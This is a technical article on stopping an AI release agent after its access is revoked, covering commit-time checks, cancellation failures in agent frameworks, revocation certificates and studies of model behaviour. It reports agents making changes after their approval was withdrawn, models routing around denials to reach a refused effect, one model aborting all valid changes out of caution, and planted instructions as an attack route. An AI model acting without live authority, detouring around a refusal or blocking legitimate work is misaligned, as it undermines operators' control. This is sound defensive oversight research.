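Revoking the release agent's access blocks its future requests, but the release service may still be working on an earlier one. That request passed the service's check while the agent had access, and the service might not check again before it changes the live servers. To stop that work, the operator needs a second check at the commit point, the last moment at which the service can still cancel the change.

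### What is still running after a revocation

An agent's work can outlast its access in several ways:

- **Queued jobs.** The service has accepted a request and put it in a queue. The worker that takes it out uses the service's own credentials and never contacts the forwarder.
- **Prepared transactions.** The service has checked the request and copied the files to the servers. One last instruction makes them live, and nothing checks the agent's access at that point.
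- **Scheduled triggers.** A timer, or an event such as a passing test, starts the release long after the agent asked for it.
- **Calls checked just before the revocation.** The gateway approved the call a few milliseconds earlier, and the call is on its way.

Failures like these have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* collects 17 security advisories about bugs, since fixed, that let Cursor, OpenClaw or Claude Code do something that an approval no longer covered or had never covered. In one, OpenClaw ran a queued action after its policy had become stricter. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is in other products. Jenkins, a program that builds and deploys software, once had a bug that let it rebuild a script after the script's approval had been revoked.

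*When Does Authorization End?* (2026) traces a grant through everything that carries its authority, up to the application's last chance to prevent an effect. It addresses two questions: whether any path to an unwanted effect remains, and whether the service's controls can close every such path while still letting the required work finish. An operator should answer the second question before choosing a release service, because some services might let a customer cancel a queued job but offer no way to stop a prepared one.

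### One release, checked at three moments

Suppose the agent plans a release at 14:00, after confirming that it may publish version 4.3. The gateway dispatches the request at 14:02. The service queues it, copies the files, and switches the live servers to the new version at 14:06, which is the commit point. The table shows what happens if the system checks the agent's access at only one of these moments.

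| Operator revokes at | Checked at planning, 14:00 | Checked at dispatch, 14:02 | Checked at commit, 14:06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 14:01 | Published | Refused | Refused |
| 14:04 | Published | Published | Refused |
| 14:07 | Published | Published | Published |

The earlier checks still save work, because a refusal at 14:00 prevents unnecessary file copying. But only the check at 14:06 can stop a release that the operator revokes at 14:04.

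Some releases have several commit points. If the service updates ten servers first and the rest an hour later, customers see a change each time. Khan recommends admitting each externally visible phase separately. A revocation between the two phases then stops the second but leaves the first ten servers on the new version.

### Checking the grant in the same step as the write

If the check at 14:06 and the write are separate steps, the service has the same race as a forwarder in a program with several threads. The release service therefore puts both steps under one lock:

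```js
function goLive(job) {
  return withLock(() => {
    const grant = grants.get(job.grantId);
    if (!grant.live || grant.version !== job.version) {
      throw new Error("not authorized");
    }
    live.version = job.version;   // the commit point
  });
}

function revoke(grantId) {
  withLock(() => { grants.get(grantId).live = false; });
}
```

Because `revoke` takes the same lock, it can't take effect between the check and the write. The service copies the files before taking the lock, so a revocation doesn't have to wait long. A real service would use a database transaction, which also survives a crash.

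*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, published in July 2026, calls this approach commit-time authorization. At the moment of the write, at least one approval must be live and cover the exact effect. The facts behind that approval must still hold, any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, and the request must have come by a permitted route.

Many services only check whether the resource has changed since the caller last read it, and refuse the write if it has. This doesn't detect a revocation, because withdrawing approval for version 4.3 doesn't change the files or the servers.

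Checking each condition separately can also go wrong. Suppose the operator approves version 4.3 while the payment settings are at version 7. Someone changes the settings to version 8, and the operator approves the release again for the new settings, then withdraws that second approval. If the service looks for any live approval, it finds the first. If it then looks for any approval that matches the current settings, it finds the second and publishes, although no live approval covers the release with the current settings. The service should therefore require a single approval to meet every condition. If the first approval has lapsed, the release can still go ahead under another that meets them all.

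### When another service holds the approval

One lock can't cover both the grant check and the write if the approvals are in one company's system and the live servers are in another's. In that case, commit-time authorization uses a reservation, which is a signed, single-use permission for one exact effect. The approval service checks the grant and issues the reservation with an expiry time. The release service uses up the reservation in the same step as the write.

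The reservation can remain valid after the grant is revoked. If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the release service may accept it up to *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after it is issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, an agent could publish for up to 11 seconds after a revocation. Preventing this requires revocable reservations or a commit that both services carry out together.

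A very short reservation blocks legitimate work. In tests with sixteen workers writing to separate targets from two cloud machines, 96.75% of attempts finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and all finished within 300 milliseconds. When the sixteen workers shared one busy program on a desktop computer, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, but over 98% finished within a second. A one-second reservation would therefore suit the release agent, provided the release service requests it only after copying the files.

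Some outside services can't check a reservation. For these, *AID-Guard* (2026) describes a fallback in which the authorizing system records each request durably before sending it, and the provider recognizes repeats so that a retry can't run the action twice. A revocation blocks the request only if it comes before the record is made. A later revocation prevents further requests but doesn't cancel the one already submitted.

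### What the enforcement tests found

The main tests of commit-time authorization used three small systems that controlled a browser, a ticket database and branches of an agent's work. Each system ran eight cases, four with valid authority and four without. The table shows how many effects each defence let through.

| Case | No check | Recheck before the write | Atomic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid authority, four cases | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
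| Authority lost before the recheck | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Authority lost between check and write | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Forged evidence | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Missing evidence | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The third row matters most for revocation. In the three cases where authority was lost late, rechecking just before the write failed to block the write each time, while the atomic check blocked all three. The results were the same when approvals and tickets belonged to different services. Writes went through whenever a revocation arrived after the recheck, but the reservation design blocked them all.

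In another test, which resembles the running example, coding agents fixed bugs in Requests, a Python library, and published the result through a release service. In twelve runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the operator's approval for production disappeared after the agent had read it. A service that checked only for changes to the code published all twelve releases. A service that also checked the approval in the same Git transaction published none of twelve, and it still allowed all twelve releases in runs where the approval remained in place. The unauthorized releases had passed their software tests, so a team looking only at test results would have missed them.

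LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has the same weakness in its approval feature. It shows the state of the resource when the model requests a write, waits for a person to approve, and then runs the write without checking the state again. In 23 runs where something changed between the request and the write, it applied 28 writes that were no longer authorized. With the new check added, the service refused all 28.

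The scores were perfect partly because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. They show that the mechanism works when the rule is right. Computer-checked proofs support the same conclusion, assuming that every effect passes through the check and that the policy names every fact that matters. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes a design that also rechecks revocation and the target at the commit point, and accepts each permission only once. Its test of a third-party reimplementation of the rival design shows why the second assumption is hard to meet, since 44.5% of commits were invalid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* replies that this version used a different policy and service, and that the attacks tested extra conditions, such as where data had come from.

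The monitor that selects a valid approval added an average of less than a millisecond to a complete request of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler program enforcing the same policy. A service that makes all the checks itself is equally safe without the monitor.

### Why a framework's cancel button is not enough

An operator who wants to stop work quickly may press "cancel" in the agent framework or rely on a time limit. Khan tested what happens to a tool that is already running when the operator cancels or the time limit expires. The table shows whether the tool's effect still happened after the stop.

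| Framework | Cancelled, tool in a separate thread | Cancelled, asynchronous tool | Time limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Effect happened | No effect | Effect happened |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect happened | Not reported | No effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect happened | No effect | Effect happened |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect happened | No effect | No effect; rejects time limits on tools it can't interrupt |
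| CrewAI | Effect happened | Not reported | Effect happened, and the caller had to wait for it |
| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Effect happened | Effect happened |

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside.

The results depend on details that an operator can't see. Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool at the points where it waits, but cancelling a task doesn't stop a separate thread that the task started. JavaScript can't interrupt its asynchronous operations, so LangGraph.js acknowledges the cancellation while the tool keeps running. Khan also found a public report of a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after a user cancelled it.

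More robust infrastructure doesn't necessarily make work easier to stop. Temporal, a system that lets long jobs survive crashes, avoids repeating finished work after a restart. But a Temporal task that doesn't regularly report back never receives notice of its cancellation. In Khan's test, a task that didn't report back produced its effect after it had appeared cancelled to the caller, while an otherwise identical task that reported back stopped in time.

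Khan's external gate adds a fence, which blocks effects that depend on revoked authority. When the operator cancels a run, the gate drops any requests waiting for approval and rejects later ones from that run, even if they come from a leftover thread. The thread may keep computing, but its request to publish fails. The gate blocked the late effects in all six frameworks. In durable mode, its fences also persisted after Khan killed and restarted the gate.

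The gate took about 53 microseconds to answer a single local program. In a set of simulated customer-service tasks, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write and released all twenty legitimate writes. Saving each decision to disk before answering raised the typical time to between 7 and 11 milliseconds, which is still negligible for a release that takes minutes.

There is still a delay between the gate approving a request and the request taking effect. In the 14:04 example, the gate had already passed the request at 14:02, and Khan notes that the gate can't recall an effect already on its way to an outside service. A gate on the agent's side therefore only checks requests at dispatch. The release service needs its own fence at the commit point to block requests the gate has already passed.

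### When to call a revocation complete

Even with fences in place, the operator has to know that every one of them has taken effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* divides the process into six stages:

1. The authorization server records the revocation.
2. It queues a message about it.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. That system checks the message and stores it.
5. Every gateway applies the revocation and returns a receipt.
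6. No forbidden effect happens during a fixed observation period.

Many systems report success at one of the first four stages. The paper tests that practice on 16 cloud machines, using the login server Keycloak and the eight gateways mentioned earlier. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. The experimenters blocked one receiver from contacting its gateways but left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, yet 112 of 225 test calls went through and changed files or database rows. The count was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. Once the experimenters removed the block, every call failed.

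The 112 calls are those assigned to the four isolated gateways, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail in practice. But it shows that an acknowledgement is not evidence of what the gateways are doing. In another test, a live agent running GPT-4.1 mini made 344 calls after a blocked revocation, and 145 of them changed something. After a normal revocation, the gateways refused all 31 of its later calls.

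Receipts from every gateway are better evidence but still not sufficient, because a gateway might return a receipt after a forbidden call has already gone through. The paper compared three rules on eight scenarios, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating a stored message as completion gave seven false successes, treating a full set of gateway receipts as completion gave five, and requiring all six stages gave none. The scenarios came from the monitor's own test suite, so this isn't an independent trial, but it shows which failures the weaker rules miss.

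### Zhu and Wang's quiescence certificate

The six-stage monitor covers only the calls it watches. In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a certificate with a broader meaning, that the withdrawn authority can produce no further effects at any listed service. They call this state quiescence. For the release agent, the procedure would be:

1. **Cut.** The operator's system raises the grant's epoch from 7 to 8. Nobody can issue or extend access under epoch 7 any more, and the system fixes the list of services and messages to account for.
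2. **Fence.** Each service installs a barrier at its own commit point and refuses anything under epoch 7 from then on.
3. **Account.** Each service finds the jobs, timers and credentials that depended on epoch 7 and records how each one ended. Shared work may continue if it switches to an independent grant.
4. **Match messages.** For every message that one service sent to another, there must be exactly one record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
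5. **Combine.** Each service signs its records, and a separate program checks them together.

The fourth step is necessary because two services can both honestly report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them.

The cut and the fences don't happen at the same instant. If the operator makes the cut at 14:04:00 and the release service installs its fence at 14:04:08, a release at 14:04:05 still goes live. The certificate allows this as long as the service issues a receipt showing that the release came before the fence. An operator reading the certificate should look for these receipts, since each one records an effect that someone may need to undo.

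There are three possible outcomes. "Quiescent" means stopped. "Not-Quiescent" means that the checker has found something still able to act. "Indeterminate" means that it can't tell. Silence never counts as success, however long it lasts. Suppose the release service's records look like this after the cut:

| Work found | What happened to it | What it means for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A release scheduled for 2 a.m. | The service deleted the timer | Closed |
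| Version 4.3, waiting in the queue | The fence refused it | Closed |
| Version 4.2.1, live three seconds before the fence | The service issued a receipt | Accounted for, but still live |
| A message from the build server | Sent, with no record of an ending | Not stopped |
| An upload at an outside company with no status page | Unknown | Cannot tell |

The overall outcome is "not stopped" because one item is known to be live, which is enough to decide the outcome however much information is missing. When the release service refuses the message, the outcome changes to "cannot tell" and stays that way until the outside company provides evidence about the upload.

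### How far the certificate can be trusted

Zhu and Wang tested their implementation on 17 cases, and all 17 produced the results they had specified beforehand. In the most informative cases, a worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a request to cancel, and then tried to carry out the effect anyway. These cases tested the same late action under different controls.

| Control | Cases | Late effect |
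|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and fence, then a restart or an out-of-date process | 2 | Refused in both |

The fence was needed because a cut alone stopped new grants but let the scheduled effect through. Two other cases lacked evidence from a service, and the checker correctly returned "cannot tell". Two had unfinished work or an unanswered message, and it returned "not stopped". The remaining six tested the record-keeping, for example by trying to reopen a finished message. Zhu and Wang also altered recorded runs in 44 ways, recomputing the digital fingerprints each time to hide the change, and a separately written checker rejected all 44.

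Everything ran locally with harmless test records. No outside service took part, so the tests don't show whether a real cloud provider could supply the necessary evidence. The certificate also depends on these assumptions:

- The list includes every service and route through which the old authority could act.
- Each service can refuse an effect at its commit point, and nothing gets around that check.
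- Every job records which grants it depends on.
- Every message between services has a unique identifier and a recorded ending.
- The records survive crashes, and nobody has stolen the signing keys.

A listed service that goes offline or can't install a fence fails safely, because the operator gets "cannot tell" and knows there is a problem. An unlisted route is more dangerous, because the checker won't look for it and may issue a wrong certificate. The `git push` route described earlier would have this effect if the operator forgot to list it.

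The two approaches suit different purposes:

| | Six-stage monitor | Quiescence certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Chosen calls at listed gateways, for a fixed period | All later effects at listed services |
| Main evidence | Gateway receipts, plus a direct look at files and databases | Fences, signed records and matched messages |
| An effect during the withdrawal | A violation if it falls in the observation period | Acceptable before the fence, with a receipt |
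| Tested on | 16 cloud machines and a real login server | Local processes |

The monitor is more practical today because it needs less cooperation from each service and has run on realistic equipment. But it can't detect a job scheduled for after its observation period, so a team should also list unfinished work, as the certificate does, even if it can't produce the certificate itself.

### Undoing what got through

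Neither method undoes effects that have already happened. Zhu and Wang treat compensation, meaning a new action that makes up for an earlier one, as a separate task with its own authorization.

If the revocation arrived when only ten servers had version 4.3, the release agent can neither finish the rollout nor reverse it. The substitute that the operator arranges in advance needs only a separate grant to restore the last working version, and the engineer on call can hold that grant. Whoever uses it should first check the receipts from before the fence to see which servers changed.

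### A drill for the whole path

A team can test all this in under an hour on a test server:

1. Create a grant that can publish only to the test server. List every queue, timer, gateway and service that could carry its work.
2. Start several releases and leave each at a different stage: one in the queue, one scheduled for ten minutes later, one waiting for approval, and one paused just after the gateway's check.
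3. Revoke the grant and note the time. Leave the agent running.
4. Let the paused release continue, and wait until the scheduled time has passed.
5. Inspect the files on the test server instead of relying on the gateway's log. If any release went live after the fence, record "not stopped".
6. Find out how each item on the list ended. If one has no recorded ending, look for it, and record "cannot tell" if nobody can find out.
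7. Ask the engineer on call to restore the previous version with the separate grant.
8. Repeat the drill with one gateway cut off from revocation messages, then again with the release service restarted straight after the revocation. If the team's dashboard reports a complete revocation while the gateway is cut off, the drill has failed, even if no release got through.

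## How an agent discovers the revocation, and what it does next

The release agent may not notice when an operator revokes its access and confirms that its work has stopped. In the basic pattern, `revoke()` empties a variable in the forwarder and sends no message. The agent finds out only if it makes another call, which fails.

If an agent learns of a revocation only when a call fails, revocation stays independent of the agent, but the agent can waste work. Suppose it needs 40 minutes to build and test version 4.3, and the operator revokes its permission to publish after five minutes. The agent spends the other 35 minutes on a release it can't publish. Its response to the error matters more than the lost time, because it might keep retrying, look for another way to publish, or leave a rollout half finished.

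### What a failed call looks like

*Concurrency Among Strangers* (Miller, Tribble and Shapiro, 2005) describes what happens in the programming language E when a lost connection permanently breaks a program's references to another machine. A direct call on a broken reference throws an exception. If the program sends a message without waiting for the result, it gets a promise, which is a placeholder for the result, and the promise breaks with the same exception. Messages to that promise fail too. For example, if the agent had already asked the promised release object to notify customers, that request would fail along with the release.

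A program can also use `whenBroken` to register a handler that E runs when the reference breaks. E keeps the handler on the program's side of the connection, so the notification doesn't depend on the failed network.

However, revoking a forwarder doesn't trigger this handler. The agent's reference to the forwarder still works, and the forwarder is what returns the error. To notify the agent, the operator's program can create a separate promise and break it when revoking:

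```
def [live, resolver] := Ref.promise()
live <- whenBroken(handler)     # the agent registers its handler
resolver.smash("revoked")       # the operator's program, after revoking
```

The agent gets the promise `live`, and the operator's program keeps `resolver`. The agent can't misuse the promise, because it gives no access to the release service. A network failure can also break the promise, so the handler should check the exception before treating the break as a revocation.

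Other systems return different errors, and most of those errors have several possible causes:

| System | What the caller gets after revocation | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript's built-in revocable proxy | `TypeError` | An ordinary bug, such as calling something that isn't a function |
| Scala's `ocaps` library | `RevokedException` | A deadline or a limit on uses |
| Cap'n Proto for Haskell | An error from every call across the membrane | A failure inside the service |
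| A web service that accepts OAuth tokens | HTTP status 401 with the code `invalid_token` | An expired or damaged token |
| A web service that recognizes the caller but refuses the request | HTTP status 403 | Access that never covered this operation |

According to MDN, a revoked JavaScript proxy stays revoked, so the error is permanent. In `ocaps`, expiry works by calling the revoker, so the agent can't tell from the exception whether a person or a timer ended its access. Terse Systems leaves recovery to each application, which might request a new capability or make the user log in again.

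A reference can also break for reasons unrelated to permission. Cap'n Web, a library for calling objects over the web, lets a program send several calls as one batch. According to Cloudflare, the batch ends once the program has waited for a result, and every remote reference received through it breaks. An agent that mistook this for a revocation would stop unnecessarily.

### Failure on use, notice and status query

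An operator can also set up its system to notify the agent of a revocation as it happens, or to answer the agent's status queries.

| | Failure on use | Notice | Status query |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent finds out | At its next call | Soon after the revocation, if the notice arrives | When it next asks |
| What the operator must add | Nothing | A channel to the agent | A service that answers queries |
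| Main weakness | The agent may already have wasted work | The agent may miss it, ignore it or believe a forged one | The agent may not ask, and the answer can go out of date |

In the example above, a notice would save almost all of the 35 minutes. An agent that checked its status every ten minutes would waste at most ten minutes.

The agent should treat a revocation notice as a reason to check its status over its authenticated connection. Otherwise, someone could stop its work by planting a false notice in a bug report. A false notice that access has returned is less harmful, because the agent's next call fails.

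### Designing the error

A single "access denied" message covers situations that call for different responses. The gateway should distinguish at least these:

| Error | Should the agent repeat the call? | What the error discloses | Who can restore access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked | No | The grant existed and someone withdrew it | The operator, by making a new grant |
| Paused | Only after the stated time | When the pause is due to end | Whoever holds the gate's `enable` method |
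| Expired | Not with the old handle; it may request renewal once | How long the grant lasted | Whoever controls renewal |
| Unreachable | Yes, after a delay | Nothing about the agent's access | Whoever runs the service or network |
| Never existed | No; it may reload its list of tools once | Nothing, if strangers always get this answer | Nobody, though the agent may request a grant |

The fourth error describes a fault, so the agent needs no new grant. If a renewal request fails because the operator has withdrawn the grant, the agent should treat "expired" as "revoked".

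A more detailed error helps the agent, but if the gateway returned "revoked" for old handles and "unknown" for invented ones, an attacker guessing handles could learn which ones had once been real. The gateway should therefore give the specific error only to the session that received the handle. The gateway code shown earlier does this by looking up the handle and the session together and returning "unknown handle" unless both match. Web services often use status 404, "not found", for the same purpose.

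The reason for a revocation can also be sensitive. If the operator suspects that an attacker controls the agent, an error reading "planted instruction detected in bug report 5512" would reveal how the attack was detected. A neutral code such as `under_review` is enough, and the operator can keep the details in a private log.

Suppose the operator revokes the agent's production access because version 4.2 was faulty, but still wants the agent to test a fix on staging, a copy of the production system that customers don't use. When the agent tries to publish version 4.3 to production, the gateway could return this record:

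```json
{
  "error": "revoked",
  "operation": "publish_production",
  "request_id": "r-7719",
  "outcome": "not_executed",
  "handle": "h31",
  "revoked_at": "2026-12-04T14:04:00Z",
  "reason": "faulty_release",
  "retry": "never",
  "contact": "release-desk",
  "separately_authorized": ["publish_staging"]
}
```

The `outcome` field covers only this request. The gateway can report `not_executed` because it refused the call before sending anything to the release service. After a timeout, it would have to report `unknown`. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a grant blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the service completed the original request.

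The last field needs the most care. Tool developers often add advice to error messages, such as the name of another tool to try, which helps when a tool is broken. But in *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that similar advice beside a denial led most of the models they tested to bring about the effect the system had just refused. Removing the advice from denials but keeping it for technical faults prevented most of these cases and barely affected recovery from faults.

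The gateway should therefore fill in `separately_authorized` from its own table of live grants, never from text that a tool's author wrote. Each entry must have its own grant and a different effect from the refused action. If the agent was refused permission to publish to production, the list can include publishing to staging, which doesn't change what customers see, but not another tool that publishes to production. If the gateway can't tell whether the effects differ, it should leave the list empty.

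### A retry policy

The software around the model should enforce the retry policy, because a model may keep trying whatever its prompt contains. For the release agent, the policy could be:

1. **Revoked or never existed.** Block further calls with that handle and send the record to the operator.
2. **Paused.** Hold the request until the stated time, then ask the agent whether it still wants to publish. By then version 4.3 may be out of date.
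3. **Expired.** Request one renewal. If that fails, stop.
4. **Unreachable.** Wait 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds before successive retries, with a small random variation. After about 31 seconds, stop and report the fault.

Every retry in the last case should carry the original `request_id`, so the release service can recognize a repeat and avoid publishing twice. Zhou and Zhang note that the service might still prevent the duplicate without reporting whether the first attempt succeeded. The agent therefore needs a separate way to check the outcome.

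### What agents did when their approval changed

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, which proposed checking authority at the commit point, also tested whether agents respond when an approval changes. It gave five models 18 tasks, each involving a lasting change to a local service. The system prompt allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held.

Once the agent's first preparation step or write had returned, the test withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Two different changes for each task gave 36 runs per model in each of three conditions:

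- **Silent:** the agent received no signal.
- **Notice:** the agent received a factual notice with the result of its preparation step.
- **Status:** the agent could call a status tool at any time.

The service didn't check authority in these runs, so only the agent could prevent an unauthorized change. The table shows how many runs completed the task by making such a change.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
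|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5, answered runs only | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The silent results partly reflect missing information rather than disobedience. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent had no tool that could reveal the change, so finishing the task meant acting without authorization. In the other 14, rereading the data would have revealed it. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authorization in eight of those and Sonnet in nine, so neither reliably rechecked without a prompt.

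Notifying agents of the revocation greatly reduced unauthorized changes. With a notice, the three strongest models made one unauthorized change between them. Sonnet made none, but over 36 runs that is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it.

The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always did, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet used it in a third of its runs and improved much less. Designers who rely on status queries should have the surrounding software send one before each important write.

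The Fable figures are less reliable because Anthropic's API refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs in this study, under a cybersecurity rule that also covers harmless security work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs aren't a random sample. The changes in approval don't seem to have caused the refusals, which were about as common in runs without a change (26 of 72) as in runs with one (81 of 216).

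Ordinary measures of success can hide this problem. The same paper added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark. When the approval disappeared just before the first change, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma made the change anyway in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark's scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only whether the database ends up correct. A team selecting agents by that score would have no reason to prefer one that noticed revocations.

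Vague warnings can also make agents abort valid changes. In another test, models saw the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort without checking again. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 invalid changes, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, giving the need to recheck as its reason. Sonnet committed none of the invalid changes but aborted 32 of the 54 valid ones. A notice should therefore identify the grant that changed, and the agent should be able to ask about the others.

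### What agents did after a refusal

The paper repeated the 18 tasks with a service that refused unauthorized changes. In 42 of the 108 runs with a change, the agent could still finish legitimately, for example by reading the new version of a record and preparing the change again. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered in 30 of the 42, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. All 13 of Fable's failures were refusals by its provider. In the other 66 runs, the owner had withdrawn access without a replacement, and the right response was to stop.

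Agents also differed in how they tried to recover. In tests with LangChain's approval feature, the four larger models reread the ticket after a refusal in all 20 runs of one set, then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones. Qwen tended to resend the refused write. If the error record marked a refusal as final, software around a model like Qwen could use that to block the repeat.

In the coding test with the Requests library, described earlier, agents had an approved alternative. The release instructions told them to publish to staging, which had its own grant, if they lost approval for production. The instructions also named a command for checking status.

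In 12 runs with the protected service, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet lost their production approval without notice, and no agent checked the status before trying to publish. After the attempt was refused, the agents published to staging in 11 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in the other. When the agents received a visible notice instead, all 12 runs ended with the agent publishing to staging.

This is encouraging, but the instructions named the alternative in advance, so the test doesn't show that agents would find a legitimate one themselves. Qwen and Gemma published anything in only 2 of their 32 runs across all conditions, mostly because they ran out of steps, so their results provide little evidence about recovery.

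Whether staging is a suitable fallback also depends on why the operator revoked access. Testing the next version there is useful after a faulty release. But if the cause was a planted instruction, the operator should revoke the staging grant too, because the agent might publish the attacker's code to a server that holds test accounts and passwords.

### Why a notice can't replace the check

An operator can revoke access after the agent's last status check but before the agent acts. Suppose the agent checks its status two seconds before it publishes, and the operator revokes access at a random moment in a ten-minute task. The chance that the revocation falls in those two seconds is 2 in 600, or 1 in 300. More frequent checks shorten this gap, but only a check in the same step as the write removes it.

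The agent also needs a chance to act on the notice. Qwen had no such chance when it sent two calls together, and LangChain gives the model no turn between a person's approval and the write. Even an agent that reads a notice may continue, as some models did with the Recuse Signal. The operator should therefore rely on the service for safety, but a notice is still worth sending because it saves work.

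### What the agent has to remember

A long-running agent may learn of a revocation and later forget it. Its software has to shorten old conversations to fit the model's context, and a summary might include "the operator approved production releases" but omit the later withdrawal.

Choi and colleagues define how much a record of grants has to preserve. Two histories can share one record only if every possible sequence of later grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both histories or after neither. They also calculate how often a shorter record must lead to mistakes. Suppose that *m* grants may or may not exist, each with equal probability, and the record keeps *b* bits of information about them. Anyone who uses it to answer a question about one grant, chosen at random, will be wrong with a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is no more than one half and

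```
-p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p) = 1 - b/m
```

If the record keeps half of the information, at least 11% of answers will be wrong on average. If it keeps 90%, at least 1.3% will be wrong. Even a cleverer model that thinks longer needs new information to beat this limit.

An agent can learn whether an action is still allowed by asking a trusted system. In one experiment, four models read short extracts from a history of grants and had to decide whether an action was still allowed. The cases came in 16 pairs with opposite answers, and a model scored a point only if it got both cases in a pair right. Three models scored 0 and the fourth scored 2. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, three models scored 16 and one scored 15. With a placebo reply that had the same format but no information, every model scored 0, so the improvement came from the answer itself, not the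 extra step.

Three of the models also scored 16 when they received evidence instead of a decision. The evidence was either a valid chain of grants or the identifiers of the grants that blocked access and the reason each had ended. An error record with a handle and a reason helps an agent in a similar way.

An agent can also keep good notes and still make bad decisions. When Gemma 4 kept its own records of grants that expired, a simple program could get the right answers from them in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma itself answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

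Since the gateway keeps the record of grants, the release agent only needs to keep the error record, a list of unfinished work and the identifier of any request whose outcome it doesn't know. At the start of each session, its software should ask the gateway which grants are live and show the model the answer. If the agent forgets anyway, the service's own check limits the harm. Qwen3.6 made eight unauthorized attempts in each of two sets of 128 runs. A system that only advised the model let all eight through in one set, and a system that enforced its decisions blocked all eight in the other.

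### Leaving a safe state

A revocation can interrupt the agent halfway through a job, leaving temporary files on the servers, a release waiting in the queue and other publishers locked out. The agent has the most information about this unfinished work, but it has just lost the access it needs to clean up.

The release service should do the essential clean-up itself, because a crashed agent can't do it. Locks and temporary files can expire after a fixed time. In E, when a connection fails, the broken reference sends its target a `reactToLostClient` message, and the target can then release whatever it was holding for that client. Revoking a forwarder doesn't trigger this message, just as it doesn't trigger `whenBroken`, so the operator's program has to tell the service about the revocation separately.

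For the rest, the operator can give the agent a narrow clean-up capability that outlives its publishing capability:

```js
function makeCleanup(releaseService, agentJobs) {
  let target = releaseService;
  function check(jobId) {
    if (target === null) throw new Error("revoked");
    if (!agentJobs.has(jobId)) throw new Error("unknown job");
  }
  const cleanup = Object.freeze({
    outcome(jobId) { check(jobId); return target.outcome(jobId); },
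    cancel(jobId)  { check(jobId); return target.cancelIfNotLive(jobId); }
  });
  const cleanupHandle = Object.freeze({ revoke() { target = null; } });
  return [cleanup, cleanupHandle];
}
```

The gateway adds a job's number to `agentJobs` whenever it accepts a request from this agent, and the agent can't edit the list. The agent can therefore cancel its own queued release but not the engineer's. It can call `outcome` to find out whether a request that timed out went through. Both methods should return only plain text.

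The design deliberately omits a method for restoring an earlier version, since that also puts software into production. If a rollout has reached only some of the servers, the agent can cancel the rest of it and tell the on-call engineer that the servers are running different versions.

The same separation matters for sagas, a long-established technique in distributed systems. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action to run if a later step fails. If one capability covers both the steps and the compensating actions, revoking it also blocks the repair. The operator should grant the compensating actions separately and give the riskier ones to someone other than the agent.

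The operator creates both capabilities before the agent starts and keeps both revoke handles. How long the second one lasts depends on the reason for the withdrawal:

```js
function withdraw(suspectAgent) {
  publishHandle.revoke();
  if (suspectAgent) cleanupHandle.revoke();
  else setTimeout(() => cleanupHandle.revoke(), 15 * 60 * 1000);
}
```

After an ordinary withdrawal, the agent has a clean-up capability for 15 minutes so it can cancel queued jobs and check outcomes. If the operator's program crashes during that time, its timer is lost and the capability stays active, so the release service should also enforce the deadline.

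If the operator suspects that someone else is directing the agent, the operator revokes both capabilities at once. Even `cancel` could do damage, because the agent's queued jobs might include an urgent security fix. The on-call engineer cleans up instead, using the gateway's list of jobs rather than the agent's account of them.

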